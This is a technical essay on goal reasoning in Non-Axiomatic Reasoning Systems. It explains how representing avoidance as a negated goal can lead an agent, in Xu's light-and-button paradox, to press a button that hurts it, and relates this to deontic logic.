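# Avoidance Represented as a Negated Goal: How It Misdirects a Reasoning Agent, and the Alternatives

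## How a reasoning agent gets from a goal to an action

Goal reasoning is how an artificial agent gets from what it wants to what it does. The agent has goals, which describe events it is to bring about, and beliefs about which events lead to which others. It starts from a goal, searches its beliefs for something that would bring the goal about, and repeats the search until it reaches an action it can carry out itself. Philosophers call this pattern practical reasoning. *What is a Joint Goal?*, a paper on games and qualitative decision theory, credits Aristotle with distinguishing practical reasoning, which ends in an action, from theoretical reasoning, which ends in a conclusion. The paper gives the example of an agent that believes it is thirsty, desires a drink, and so goes to the pub.

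Agents also have events to avoid. A designer who already has machinery for goals may well reuse it and tell the agent to avoid an event X by giving it the goal "not X". This is a negated goal, an ordinary goal whose content is the absence of something. Xu (2026) argues in *Anti-Goal Reasoning* that this shortcut can lead an agent to perform the very action that causes X. His example, the light-and-button paradox, uses Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL), which Pei Wang designed for systems that have to reason with too little knowledge and too few computing resources. Any reasoning system built on NAL is called a Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS). Seeing how such a system gets from a goal to an action when nothing goes wrong makes the paradox easier to follow.

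"Want", "desire" and "averse" are technical terms in this literature. They describe which sentences are in the agent's memory and which inferences start from them, and they imply nothing about feelings.

### What "avoid" can mean

Take a cook who is to avoid burning her hand on a stove. At least five different things could be true of her.

She may want the absence of a burn as a result to achieve, in the way she wants a clean kitchen. Then anything that tends to leave her hand unburned is a way to get what she wants, including reading the newspaper. She may instead be averse to the burn, which gives her a reason against anything that would lead to it but no reason to do anything else. Or she may merely have no desire for the burn and no objection to it, in which case nothing follows about what she should do.

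Besides these attitudes, "avoid" can also describe conduct. If a flame is creeping towards her sleeve, she avoids the burn by turning off the gas. This is active prevention, which means avoiding an event by taking an action without which it would occur. If the hotplate is glowing, she avoids the burn by keeping her hand where it is. This is passive avoidance, which means avoiding an event by withholding the action that would cause it.

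A cook with the same aversion may need to act to prevent an outcome one day and refrain from causing it the next, depending on the state of the stove. A notation for avoidance therefore has to let the agent's beliefs about the situation determine whether it acts. The negated goal represents a cook who wants something to be absent. Xu proposes a separate kind of sentence, the anti-goal, to represent a cook who is averse to it.

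### Reasoning backward from an end to a means

A reasoning agent gets from a goal to an action by backward inference, which derives a means from an end. If A leads to C and the agent wants C, it comes to want A. For example, a cook wants hot soup. A lit ring under the pot leads to hot soup, so she wants the ring lit. Turning the knob leads to a lit ring, so she wants the knob turned, which she can do directly. NAL calls an event the agent can carry out directly an operation, and Xu marks it with an arrow, as in ↑press for pressing a button. An event the agent desires to realize carries an exclamation mark, as in *soup!*, *ring!* and *↑turn!*.

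NAL derives its backward steps from its forward ones by a general method, which Xu restates. Suppose a rule lets the agent infer that G is the case from a background belief J and the belief that G′ is the case. Then the agent may also derive the goal G′! from J and the goal G!, so that what would have been a reason to expect G becomes a means to achieve it.

A means is sufficient for an end if the end comes about once the means is in place, and necessary if the end does not come about without it. Lighting the ring is sufficient for hot soup but not necessary, since the microwave would also work. Backward inference requires only sufficiency. The belief "A leads to C" covers what happens when A occurs, but not what happens when it doesn't.

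This gap is harmless for most positive goals. Soup does not heat up on its own, so an action that is sufficient to heat it usually makes a difference too. The gap causes problems when the goal is an absence, such as not burning one's hand. People who read a newspaper almost always end up with an unburned hand, so reading qualifies as a sufficient means under the rule, even though the hand would have been fine without it.

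### Truth as a record of evidence

So far, the cook's beliefs have been simply yes or no. In NAL, every belief has numbers that measure the evidence behind it, and the agent uses them to choose among competing actions.

The central kind of statement is the implication A ⇒ C, read "if A, then C". Evidence for it consists of cases in which A and C go together, and evidence against it of cases in which A occurs without C. Write w⁺ for the amount of positive evidence, w⁻ for the negative, and w for the total. Wang (2010), in *Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL) Specification*, defines two numbers from these:

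f = w⁺ / w  and  c = w / (w + k)

The first, frequency, is the share of the evidence that is positive. The second, confidence, rises from 0 towards 1 as evidence accumulates but never reaches it. The constant k, which Wang calls the evidential horizon, sets the amount of future evidence against which the present evidence is weighed. He treats k as a personality parameter, which may differ between systems. The usual choice is k = 1, which gives a confidence of 0.5 after one observation, 0.9 after nine and 0.99 after ninety-nine (own calculation). The pair ⟨f; c⟩ is the statement's truth-value. If the cook has touched a glowing hotplate ten times and burned herself on eight of them, her belief that touching leads to a burn has the truth-value ⟨0.8; 0.91⟩ (own calculation).

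A running system rarely counts in this way. Xu points out that truth-values come from input or inference, and that the counts only define what the numbers mean, much as a standard of length gives meaning to measurements that nobody checks against it directly. But implementations do count when they learn from their own behaviour. Hammer (2022), in *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory*, defines the counts for beliefs of the form (A, op) ⇒ B, "if A happens and the agent then performs op, B follows". Positive evidence is the number of times A happened, the agent performed op, and B followed. Negative evidence is the number of times A happened and the agent performed op, but B did not follow. Occasions on which the agent did *not* perform op enter neither count, which causes the gap in backward inference.

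Negation swaps the two piles of evidence: what counted for the statement now counts against it, and the reverse. Frequency turns from f into 1 − f, and confidence stays put. Since the evidence against A ⇒ C is exactly the evidence for A ⇒ ¬C, the two statements

¬(A ⇒ C)  and  A ⇒ ¬C

come to the same thing in NAL. Denying that touching the plate leads to a burn amounts to asserting that touching it leads to no burn, and the cook's belief in this has the truth-value ⟨0.2; 0.91⟩. A reader who has had a course in classical logic will find this strange, because there the denial of "if A then C" asserts only that A holds while C fails. The NAL equivalence will matter a good deal later, when the question becomes where in a goal the "not" belongs.

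NAL also distinguishes unknown statements from false ones, which a two-valued logic cannot do. A statement is unknown if the agent has no evidence about it, and its confidence is c = 0. If the agent has evidence and all of it is negative, the statement is totally false, with frequency 0 and a confidence above 0. Xu contrasts this with the idealized logic from which NAL starts, which treats everything outside the system's knowledge as false.

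### Desire as a kind of belief

Goals need a measure of strength as well. Wang and Hammer (2015), in *Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI*, get one without a second scale. They introduce a statement D that stands for the desired state, the state in which every goal of the system has come true, and define the desire-value of any statement G as the truth-value of

G ⇒ D

The system never stores D, and nobody writes out its content. D is a device for the designer, and the arithmetic works as long as D means the same thing each time it appears. Wang and Hammer also interpret the frequency intuitively as the share of G's consequences that would be good with respect to the system's goals. The cook who merely does not want a burn corresponds to a desire-value with confidence 0, because she has no evidence that a burn would lead either toward or away from what she wants.

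The definition turns backward inference into ordinary forward deduction. The agent believes A ⇒ C, and its goal C! is short for C ⇒ D. Chaining the two gives A ⇒ D, which is the goal A!.

Each premise has its own frequency and confidence, so the logic also needs a formula for the conclusion. NAL's deduction function, F_ded, takes premises with the values ⟨f₁; c₁⟩ and ⟨f₂; c₂⟩ and assigns the conclusion

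⟨f₁f₂; f₁f₂c₁c₂⟩

Both numbers shrink or stay the same with each link in the chain, so a means far from the goal inherits less desire than one close to it.

Xu notes that Wang's book on NAL leaves open which formula the goal rules should use, and that some earlier work used ⟨f₁f₂; c₁c₂⟩ for goal deduction, where, unlike in F_ded, the frequencies don't lower the confidence. He argues for F_ded because he thinks a goal rule should use the same formula as the forward rule it comes from. Other earlier work had already used F_ded for goals, including Hammer (2022) and Isaev (2024), whose *NARS implementation in MeTTa* describes a NARS written in the MeTTa programming language.

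The two formulas agree when the means works reliably but differ when it works only some of the time. The table shows the desire-value that A receives at different frequencies of the belief A ⇒ C, given a fully desired goal, ⟨1.0; 0.9⟩, and a confidence of 0.9 in that belief (own calculation).

| Frequency of A ⇒ C | Desire-value of A by F_ded | Desire-value of A by the earlier formula |
|---|---|---|
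| 1.0 | ⟨1.0; 0.81⟩ | ⟨1.0; 0.81⟩ |
| 0.8 | ⟨0.8; 0.65⟩ | ⟨0.8; 0.81⟩ |
| 0.2 | ⟨0.2; 0.16⟩ | ⟨0.2; 0.81⟩ |
| 0.0 | ⟨0.0; 0.00⟩ | ⟨0.0; 0.81⟩ |

In the bottom row, where A has never led to C, the agent using the earlier formula concludes with some confidence that A is undesirable. With F_ded, it draws no conclusion about whether A is desirable. F_ded seems more sensible here, since the fact that whistling never heats soup is no reason against whistling. The drawback is that F_ded passes on support for an action but almost no opposition to it.

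### From desire to action

A system usually has several goals at once, and one goal can favor an action that another opposes. The cook has a reason to pick up the pan, which is hunger, but the hot handle is a reason not to.

NAL merges such verdicts by the revision rule, which adds up the evidence on each side. Suppose hunger gives picking up the pan a desire-value of ⟨1.0; 0.9⟩, which is nine units of positive evidence, and the hot handle gives it ⟨0.0; 0.8⟩, which is four units of negative evidence. Nine of the thirteen units are positive, so the merged desire-value is about ⟨0.69; 0.93⟩ (own calculation). Its frequency is between the two original frequencies, and its confidence is higher than either original confidence. *A General Theory of Intelligence*, an online book on the theory behind NARS, describes the merged frequency as a compromise between conflicting premises.

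It is less clear where the opposing value comes from. In Wang and Hammer's illustration, one goal gives a statement S₂ a high desire-value, and the system then adopts another goal that it can reach only if S₂ does not come true. They write that S₂ receives a second desire-value, with a low frequency, by deduction, and that revision may then lower the total so much that the system drops S₂. If deduction here means F_ded, the second value has a confidence close to zero, as in the bottom row of the table, and revision barely changes the first value (own calculation). The illustration works with the earlier formula, or with an extra step through negation. The theory had therefore left open how an agent should register that something counts *against* an action before anyone based a paradox on it.

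Revision is legitimate only when the two bodies of evidence are distinct. If the cook hears about one accident from two colleagues, she should not count two accidents. Hammer and Lofthouse (2020), in *'OpenNARS for Applications'*, describe how their implementation, ONA, prevents this kind of double counting. Every event carries a stamp that lists the inputs it derives from, and the system draws no inference from two premises whose stamps overlap. Isaev's system applies the same test before revising a belief. If two versions of the belief share evidence, it keeps the one with the higher confidence.

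*The self-organization of goals*, a section of the same online book, says that a derived goal becomes independent of the original goal once the system has it, and that achieving it may make the original goal impossible. Pooling therefore comes before commitment. A newly derived goal first adjusts the desire-value of the event in question, and the system then pursues only events whose desire-value is high. The course notes *Problem Solving and Decision Making* also put revision before the rule that turns a matter of degree into a yes or a no. This order helps against conflicts with goals the system has already considered but, as the book acknowledges, cannot help where the agent's beliefs are mistaken.

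For the yes or no, the implementations reduce the two numbers of a desire-value to one, the expectation:

e = c(f − ½) + ½

Hammer and Lofthouse give this formula, Hammer repeats it, and *DriftScript* (Brady, 2026) uses it for DriftNARS, a more recent offshoot of ONA. With k = 1 it equals (w⁺ + ½) / (w + 1), which is the frequency the agent would have if it added one imaginary observation, half positive and half negative, to its evidence (own calculation). An action the agent knows nothing about gets an expectation of ½, and the expectation moves towards the frequency as evidence accumulates.

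The system executes an operation when the operation's expectation exceeds a decision threshold. Hammer calls the threshold a hyperparameter, meaning a number the designer sets beforehand, and Brady makes it configurable. Only Isaev gives a figure, "usually around 0.5". With a threshold of exactly 0.5, an operation passes if there is any evidence and more than half of it is positive (own calculation). A higher threshold also requires a minimum amount of evidence.

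In Hammer's published procedure, the system takes a goal G and goes through all its beliefs of the form (X, op) ⇒ G. For each belief, it computes a desire-value for op by two deductions. The first passes desire from G to the sequence "X, then op", and the second takes account of whether X has just happened. The system executes the operation with the highest value if that value exceeds the threshold. Otherwise, the conditions X become goals and the system searches for ways to achieve them. In one of Brady's examples, the agent wants to be inside a house. It believes that unlocking the door with a key in hand gets it inside, and that picking up the key it sees puts the key in hand. It therefore picks up the key and then unlocks the door. Brady adds that the system may not succeed with chains of arbitrary length, since success depends on the time available and the threshold.

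This procedure keeps the best candidate and does not pool the candidates. If one belief strongly supports an operation and another counts against it, the published loop acts on the first. Wang and Hammer's account would merge the two. Whether a given NARS selects or merges can determine whether a good argument against an action corrects a bad argument for it.

If no operation clears the threshold, the agent does nothing. Xu describes inaction as the system's default when motivation is insufficient, though he gives no number for "sufficient". Wang and Hammer similarly have the system compare pursuing each candidate with not pursuing it. Passive avoidance is easy for such an agent because it stays still unless a goal prompts it to act, but even a stray goal can be enough to do that.

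### Light, button, food

Xu's first case study demonstrates the whole process, from goal to action, on a task with nothing to avoid. The agent wants food. It can perceive a light and press a button, and food appears when it presses the button while the light is on.

A run lasts 160 working cycles. In the first 80 the agent engages in motor babbling, which means that it presses or refrains at random so as to have something to learn from. An agent with no experience of its own actions has no beliefs of the form (X, op) ⇒ G, and so could never derive an operation. From the babbling it learns

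(light, ↑press) ⇒ food ⟨1.0; 0.99⟩

From cycle 81 on, its goals drive the button. Two deductions lead from the wish for food to the press. The first passes the desire for food back to the whole sequence of light and pressing:

(light, ↑press) ⇒ food ⟨1.0; 0.99⟩ and food! ⟨1.0; 0.9⟩ give (light, ↑press)! ⟨1.0; 0.89⟩

The second uses the fact that the light is on, which leaves only the pressing still to be done:

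(light, ↑press)! ⟨1.0; 0.89⟩ and light ⟨1.0; 0.9⟩ give ↑press! ⟨1.0; 0.8⟩

The frequencies are all 1, so F_ded reduces to multiplying the confidences: 0.99 × 0.9 is 0.89, and 0.89 × 0.9 is 0.80. Xu introduces both the goal and the observation of the light with a confidence of 0.99 but then calculates with 0.9. The slip doesn't matter, because he presents the figures as illustrative, and using 0.99 throughout would only have raised the final confidence to 0.97. By the formula from the implementations, ↑press! ⟨1.0; 0.8⟩ has an expectation of 0.9 (own calculation), well above a threshold of 0.5, so the agent presses.

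When the light is off, the agent keeps still because its belief about pressing applies only when the light is on. An observation of ⟨0.0; 0.9⟩ for the light makes the second deduction yield ⟨0.0; 0.0⟩, so the expectation of pressing is ½ (own calculation).

Xu externally scores each appearance of food as +1 and plots the running total, which keeps rising after the babbling ends. He presents this only as a check on a minimal system with a vocabulary of a few words. The same pattern appears in DriftNARS. Brady supplies no rule, but lets the system observe twice that seeing food and then grabbing leads to having food, and sets the goal of having food. The next time food is in sight, the system grabs. In another of his tests, where the system executes a press in pursuit of a goal, the logged decision expectation is 0.7916. If the frequency was 1, the confidence was about 0.58 (own calculation),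 so these systems do act on much less evidence than in Xu's illustration.

The agent never asks, in either deduction, what would have happened if it had not pressed the button. If food had followed the light whether or not the agent pressed the button, the same premises would still have led it to press, and the mistake would have wasted one movement.

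## The light-and-button paradox, step by step

In the food example, a needless press wastes one movement. Xu's paradox keeps the light and the button but replaces the food with *hurt*, an event the agent should avoid, so a needless press can now do harm. The agent ends up pressing the button to stay unhurt, at a moment when pressing will probably hurt it.

### Three assumptions

Xu derives this result from three assumptions, each of which looks reasonable on its own:

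- A1: If the agent believes A ⇒ C and wants to realize C, it should be able to derive, by strong inference, that it should realize A.
- A2: If the agent believes A ⇒ C and wants to avoid C, it should be able to derive, by strong inference, that it should avoid A.
- A3: "Avoid G" means the goal ¬G!.

An inference is strong if it can bring the confidence of its conclusion close to 1. Deduction is strong in this sense, but induction, which generalizes from cases, is not. Under the formulas in Isaev's system, the conclusion of a single inductive step never has a confidence above ½ (own calculation).

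A1 is the backward inference that leads from hot soup to turning the knob. A2 is its counterpart for avoidance. If touching a glowing hotplate leads to a burn, a cook who wants to avoid burns should avoid touching it. Xu takes only A1 from NAL. He regards A2 as self-evident and A3 as a convention among people who work with NARS.

Under A3, the existing rules for pursuing goals must also produce A2, so the agent should derive a firm ¬↑press! from "pressing leads to hurt" and the goal ¬hurt!.

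### Two beliefs that seem to conflict

The agent in Xu's example has two beliefs and one goal:

(light, ↑press) ⇒ hurt ⟨0.7; 0.99⟩

↑press ⇒ ¬hurt ⟨0.9; 0.99⟩

¬hurt! ⟨1.0; 0.99⟩

Under the light, pressing leads to hurt 70% of the time. Pressing in general leads to no hurt 90% of the time. The two beliefs look as if they could not both be right, but a simple history makes both of them true. Suppose the agent has pressed the button 700 times (own calculation):

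| | Presses | Presses followed by hurt | Share without hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light on | 100 | 70 | 0.3 |
| Light off | 600 | 0 | 1.0 |
| All presses | 700 | 70 | 0.9 |

The first belief summarizes the top row and the second the bottom row. Pressing looks safe overall because six out of seven presses happened in the dark. With k = 1, a hundred presses give a confidence of 0.990 and seven hundred give 0.999, slightly more than the 0.99 in Xu's second belief. The calculations below use Xu's figures.

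Suppose also that waiting has never hurt the agent, whether the light was on or off. Then the button is of no use to it, because pressing is only as safe as waiting when the light is off and usually hurts when it is on. Xu likewise expects, without using the count, that a rational subject does not press when the light comes on and has no need to press when it is off.

The cook could have a similar history. She touches hotplates mostly to wipe them, and mostly when they are cold, so touching one usually doesn't burn her. It would be odd for her to conclude that touching hotplates is a way to avoid burns.

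### With the light off

The agent with the negated goal does draw that conclusion. Its second belief has the form A ⇒ C, with ↑press as A and ¬hurt as C, and it wants C. By A1 it should want A:

↑press ⇒ ¬hurt ⟨0.9; 0.99⟩ and ¬hurt! ⟨1.0; 0.99⟩ give ↑press!

The new goal has the desire-value ⟨0.9; 0.88⟩ with F_ded and ⟨0.9; 0.98⟩ with the formula from earlier practice. The expectations are 0.85 and 0.89 (own calculation), both well above a threshold of 0.5, so the agent presses the button.

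Pressing the button in the dark does no harm, but it also achieves nothing, because no hurt was coming. Xu already counts this as a failure, since the fact that non-hurt follows pressing does not show that pressing is needed to avoid hurt. Yet the derivation applies the backward rule correctly, and all its premises are true.

### With the light on

The light comes on, and the agent observes it with the truth-value ⟨1.0; 0.99⟩. The belief about pressing the button while the light is on becomes relevant and should keep the agent from pressing it.

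To bring this belief to bear on the goal ¬hurt!, the agent has to restate it as a belief about ¬hurt. Negation swaps the evidence for and against, so the belief becomes

(light, ↑press) ⇒ ¬hurt ⟨0.3; 0.99⟩

The same two deductions as in the food example then give ↑press! ⟨0.3; 0.97⟩ by the earlier formula and ↑press! ⟨0.3; 0.09⟩ by F_ded (own calculation). In both results the frequency is below ½, which counts against pressing. The agent's beliefs and goal supply no other reason not to press.

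However, the argument from the dark still holds, because the belief ↑press ⇒ ¬hurt is unconditional and so applies whether the light is on or off. The agent therefore has two desire-values for the same press: ⟨0.9; 0.98⟩ and ⟨0.3; 0.97⟩ by the earlier formula, or ⟨0.9; 0.88⟩ and ⟨0.3; 0.09⟩ by F_ded.

Xu decides between the two conclusions by comparing the frequencies of the beliefs they draw on. The belief behind ↑press! has a frequency of 0.9, and the one behind the opposing conclusion, which he writes as ¬↑press!, has a frequency of 0.7. The desire to press should therefore be stronger, so he concludes that the agent may press even under the light. This fits the principle in *The self-organization of goals* that the goal with the higher desire-value takes precedence when commands conflict. But a NARS can also merge the two values, and merging might have given ¬↑press! enough weight to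 stop the agent from pressing.

The agent presses the button under both the earlier formula and F_ded. With k = 1, a confidence of c stands for c / (1 − c) units of evidence. Under the earlier formula, the general belief contributes about 49 units, nine tenths of them in favor of pressing, and the belief about the light contributes about 33, three tenths of them in favor. The merged frequency is 0.66. Under F_ded, the general belief contributes about 7.5 units and the belief about the light only 0.1, so the merged frequency is 0.89 (own calculation).

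With the earlier formula and merged values, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 would make the agent hold still under the light, where its expectation is 0.66, but keep pressing uselessly in the dark, where it is 0.89. With F_ded, both expectations round to 0.85, so no practical threshold separates them (own calculation).

F_ded gives an even stranger result if the light is a more reliable warning. Suppose all 100 presses under the light had hurt the agent. The general belief would still have a frequency of 600/700, or 0.86. The restated belief about the light would have a frequency of 0, so under F_ded the objection to pressing would be ⟨0.0; 0.0⟩, which is no evidence. The agent would press with an expectation of 0.80 and get hurt every time. With the earlier formula, the objection keeps nearly all its strength, but the merged frequency is still 0.52, just enough to pass a threshold of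 0.5 (own calculation).

This is a failure of A2. When pressing is certain to hurt, an agent meant to avoid hurt should have a strong inference against pressing, but with F_ded the negated goal gives it none. Xu recommends F_ded for goal rules, together with a separate representation of avoidance that does not need this restatement.

### When the agent may not merge

In the calculation so far, the agent merges its two desire-values freely. But merging them by revision requires distinct bodies of evidence, and both values here come from the same goal.

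The stamps that Hammer and Lofthouse attach to events show the overlap. Input 1 is the goal ¬hurt!, input 2 is the general belief, input 3 is the belief about the light, and input 4 is the observation of the light. The argument for pressing rests on inputs 1 and 2, and the argument against it rests on inputs 1, 3 and 4. Both use input 1, so a system that applied the test strictly would not merge them. If the agent learned the two beliefs from its own presses, their evidence also overlaps, since the 100 presses under the light are among the 700.

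The obvious fallback is the choice rule, which keeps one of two competing values unchanged. In Wang's (2012) examples in *NAL-Examples.txt*, a system that revises ⟨1; 0.8⟩ with ⟨0; 0.5⟩ gets ⟨0.8; 0.83⟩. When it chooses between the same two values, it keeps ⟨1; 0.8⟩, and the contrary evidence has no effect.

There are two standards for choosing. According to the course notes *Inference Rules*, the system prefers the higher confidence when the question is how true a statement is, and the higher expectation when it has to select among candidates. For the light and the button, the standard makes no difference (own calculation):

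| How the agent settles the conflict under the light | Earlier formula | F_ded |
|---|---|---|
| Merges both values | ⟨0.66; 0.99⟩, expectation 0.66 | ⟨0.89; 0.88⟩, expectation 0.85 |
| Keeps the value with the higher confidence | ⟨0.9; 0.98⟩, expectation 0.89 | ⟨0.9; 0.88⟩, expectation 0.85 |
| Keeps the value with the higher expectation | ⟨0.9; 0.98⟩, expectation 0.89 | ⟨0.9; 0.88⟩, expectation 0.85 |

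With the earlier formula, the two confidence values are close, at 0.98 and 0.97, and the gap comes entirely from the extra deduction that brings in the observation of the light. A more realistic history would not reverse the gap. Every press under the light is also a press, so an agent that learns from its own presses can never have less evidence for the general belief than for the specific one. Choosing by confidence therefore routinely favors the general belief, which leaves out the light.

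In *The Conceptual Design of OpenNARS 3.1.0*, Wang, Hammer and colleagues (2020) describe a system that keeps several truth-values for the same statement even after merging them, partly because evidence may overlap and partly because some beliefs depend on context. They want to treat desires the same way. An agent built this way would at least keep the warning about the light. But the ranking they propose uses confidence, sharpness (how far the expectation is from ½), directness and recentness. None of these favors a belief because its condition fits the present situation, and the general belief also ranks higher on sharpness (own calculation).

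### Whether experience corrects the mistake

An agent that presses while the light is on keeps collecting evidence. Each painful press lowers the frequency of ↑press ⇒ ¬hurt, which might eventually teach the agent to stop. How far the frequency can fall depends on how often the light is on.

If a share p of all presses happens under the light, 70% of those hurt, and all other presses are harmless, the general belief settles at a frequency of 1 − 0.7p. In the history of 700 presses, p is one seventh and the frequency is 0.9. If the light is on half the time and the agent presses regardless, the frequency falls to 0.65. Merging then gives a frequency for pressing under the light of 0.51 by the earlier formula and 0.63 by F_ded. Both exceed the threshold of 0.5, so the agent goes on pressing (own calculation, with the confidences as before).

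The light has to be on more often than that before the evidence stops the agent from pressing under it. With the earlier formula and merging, the agent stops once p exceeds about 0.52. If it only chooses between the values, p has to exceed 0.71. Even then, it may not stop permanently. If the agent still presses in the dark, all its presses are now harmless, and they raise the frequency of the general belief until it starts pressing under the light again (own calculation).

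The agent's beliefs become more accurate with every press, so they are not at fault. Over another 700 occasions with the original mix of light and dark, the agent would be hurt about 70 times if it pressed each time, and never if it had not received the goal ¬hurt! and had stayed still (own calculation).

### How common the convention is

The paradox matters in practice only if designers express avoidance as a negated goal. Xu describes A3 as a convention that earlier work with NARS often followed but seldom stated. He cites no program, example file or paper that uses it.

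The published examples, by contrast, have positive goals. SWI-Prolog's *Example-NAL8-2-complete.txt*, a worked example of NAL's rules for goals and operations, starts from the goal that a door be open. The system reasons back from that goal to holding the key, being at the door and picking up the key from a desk. In Hammer and Lofthouse's experiments, ONA has to unscrew a screw without a screwdriver, which it does by melting and reshaping a toothbrush. It also has to turn on a switch it has not seen before. Brady's DriftNARS examples involve getting food and getting into a house.

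Games usually give players something to avoid. In *NARS-FighterPlane* (2021), Boyang Xu had OpenNARS and ONA steer a fighter plane that shoots at enemy planes. The program regularly gives the system the goal of being good, and tells it that it is good now when a bullet hits an enemy. Colliding with an enemy produces no corresponding feedback. Boyang Xu lists a punishment for collisions as a future improvement, but proposes no notation for it. He also asks what the system would do if moving left would both bring positive feedback for a hit and cause a collision. Boyang Xu is a different person from Bowen Xu, who devised the paradox and thanks him for discussions in the acknowledgments of *Anti-Goal Reasoning*.

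The closest match to A3 in these sources is a measure of the system's overall state. Wang and colleagues have OpenNARS continuously evaluate itself in four ways, one of which is busyness, or how short of time it is. Busyness should stay near 0.5, away from both extremes. They combine the four evaluations into a single "pleasure value", in which busyness appears as not(|2b − 1|), where b is the level of busyness. This makes the absence of an extreme part of what the system aims for, much as A3 does. But the pleasure value is for controlling attention, and the system does not derive button presses from it in the way the paradox describes.

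The only evidence that people use A3 is therefore Xu's own report. He is in a good position to know, since he works in the Temple University department where Hammer worked on ONA, and informal practice may well not appear in published files. But his report does not show how many systems are affected. A designer would be tempted to use the convention in any case, because ¬G! is already a well-formed goal and the published examples contain no other way to tell a NARS what to avoid.

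### A derivation on paper

Xu derives the paradox by hand and reports no run of an agent that follows A3. He ran his system on four test cases, all of which use his repaired representation. He is suitably careful to say that the agent "may press" under the light.

Two details could keep an existing NARS from behaving as the derivation predicts. The first is the form of the general belief. The decision procedures of Hammer and Isaev use beliefs of the form (X, op) ⇒ G, where X is an event that has just happened, and ↑press ⇒ ¬hurt has no X. However, any event that is nearly always present, such as the sight of the button, can serve as X. The extra deduction (F_ded) lowers the desire-value from ⟨0.9; 0.88⟩ to ⟨0.9; 0.79⟩, with an expectation of 0.81, and the agent still presses (own calculation).

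The agent also needs a way to know that something did *not* happen, because it cannot perceive an absence the way it perceives a light. Xu explains that a negative observation usually comes from a failed anticipation, in this case when the agent expects hurt and none comes. The 600 harmless presses in the dark therefore count as negative observations only if the agent expected them to hurt. It might expect this after a few painful presses under the light, having learned that pressing leads to hurt. In ONA, each harmless press would then add negative evidence to this belief, and only an actual hurt would add enough positive evidence to outweigh it.

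But such an agent has learned ↑press ⇒ hurt with a low frequency, and the paradox requires ↑press ⇒ ¬hurt with a high one. The two are equivalent in NAL, but a program may store them separately, and Isaev's procedure retrieves beliefs by matching their consequent to the goal. Without a step that converts one into the other, the procedure might find no belief that matches the goal ¬hurt!, and the agent would stay still and avoid hurt by luck. Xu's own implementation can form beliefs with ¬hurt as the consequent, so this obstacle is not general.

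A simple test would be to give OpenNARS or ONA the goal ¬hurt!, let it babble with the light on for about one press in seven, and then count its presses with the light on and with the light off.

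## Why the paradox arises: misplaced negation or missing comparison

A run like that would show whether an existing NARS produces the paradox, but not why. Xu blames the notation. He thinks ¬hurt! has two possible meanings, and that the derivation of ↑press! depends on the one the designer did not intend. A rival explanation is that the agent knows how often it stays unhurt after pressing, but never compares this with how often it stays unhurt after waiting (own argument). This explanation does not involve negation, so one way to separate the two is to take the negation out of the example and see whether the agent still presses.

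### Two places for the "not"

In G ⇒ D, whose truth-value measures how strongly the agent wants G, a "not" can go in at either end:

(¬G) ⇒ D  and  G ⇒ (¬D)

On the pursuit reading, (¬G) ⇒ D, the absence of G leads to the desired state. On the aversion reading, G ⇒ (¬D), the presence of G leads to an undesired state. Xu argues that designers who write ¬G! for "avoid G" mean aversion, but the agent, following its rules, processes ¬G! as pursuit.

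The two readings draw on different evidence. Suppose the cook looks back on a hundred evenings, and let "the evening went well" stand in for D (own calculation):

| | Evenings | Went well |
|---|---|---|
| With a burn | 5 | 0 |
| Without a burn | 95 | 60 |

The evenings with a burn give burn ⇒ ¬D the truth-value ⟨1.0; 0.83⟩, and the evenings without one give ¬burn ⇒ D the truth-value ⟨0.63; 0.99⟩. Every burn so far has spoiled the evening, but evenings without a burn have not always been good, since the soup may still be cold.

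Earlier NARS practice used a rule that conflated the two. Xu reports that it derived ¬G! with the value ⟨1 − f; c⟩ from G! with the value ⟨f; c⟩. For the cook, burn! has the value ⟨0.0; 0.83⟩, so the rule gives ¬burn! the value ⟨1.0; 0.83⟩. This correctly measures her aversion to burns, but it greatly overstates how much an unburned hand helps her get what she wants, because it leaves out the 95 relevant evenings (own calculation).

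In the light-and-button example, the steps need the following readings:

| Step | Reading it needs |
|---|---|
| The designer writes "avoid hurt" as ¬hurt! | hurt ⇒ (¬D) |
| The agent goes from ↑press ⇒ ¬hurt to ↑press! | (¬hurt) ⇒ D |
| "Pressing under the light leads to hurt" counts as a reason to avoid pressing | hurt ⇒ (¬D) |

Xu traces the paradox to this change of reading. He calls the middle step "internally coherent", since pressing counts as a means if the absence of hurt is an end. On the aversion reading, the step does not follow, because the belief about pressing ends in ¬hurt while the aversion starts from hurt, so the two do not connect directly.

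However, the agent never has to change its reading. The earlier calculation for the lit button used the pursuit reading throughout, restating the warning about the light as a belief about ¬hurt, and the agent still pressed the button. The change of reading happens between the designer, who means aversion, and the agent, which reasons from pursuit (own argument).

### Why nobody could write "not-D"

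Before Xu's paper, a designer who meant G ⇒ ¬D could not simply write that, because ¬D had no meaning in NAL. D is a designer's device, not a statement for which the agent can gather evidence, and the theory never specified what its negation would summarize. NAL treats ¬(A ⇒ C) and A ⇒ ¬C as equivalent, which would turn ¬(G ⇒ D) into G ⇒ ¬D, but only if D is the kind of term that has a negation.

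To be useful, ¬D has to mean something narrower than "every state other than D". Xu provisionally tries the broad reading, under which G would count as leading to an undesired state whenever G occurs and the desired state does not follow. But D requires every goal to have come true, so one unmet goal would be enough for ¬D. The cook would then have to be averse to reading the newspaper, because the kitchen floor is still dirty when she finishes (own argument).

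### Forbidden, or merely not required

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, makes a similar distinction. "You must not feed the ducks" forbids feeding them, whereas "you need not feed the ducks" only denies a duty to feed them. If O means "it is obligatory that" and p means "you feed the ducks", the first sentence is O¬p and the second is ¬Op. A cook's aversion to burns resembles the first, and a mere lack of desire for a burn resembles the second.

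Alan Ross Anderson proposed to define obligation in terms of a bad state. Smiley, in *Relative necessity*, summarizes the definition: an action is forbidden if doing it entails a sanction, and obligatory if omitting it does. Anderson left the sanction unspecified. Lokhorst (2008), in *Anderson's Relevant Deontic and Eubouliatic Systems*, gives a later version as

O A = ¬A → V

where V stands for "the violation" or "the bad thing". The mirror image uses a good state. Lokhorst (2006), in *Andersonian Deontic Logic, Propositional Quantification, and Mally*, writes it as

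O A = e → A

where e stands for "the good thing", or, in Stig Kanger's version, for what morality requires. If V is the negation of e, the two definitions come to the same thing, because Anderson's logic lets one reverse an implication by negating both sides (own derivation).

Under the definition with V, a ban on hurt becomes hurt → V, which has the same form as the aversion reading, hurt ⇒ ¬D. Bans of this form also satisfy assumption A2. If pressing leads to hurt, and hurt leads to V, then pressing leads to V and is forbidden too.

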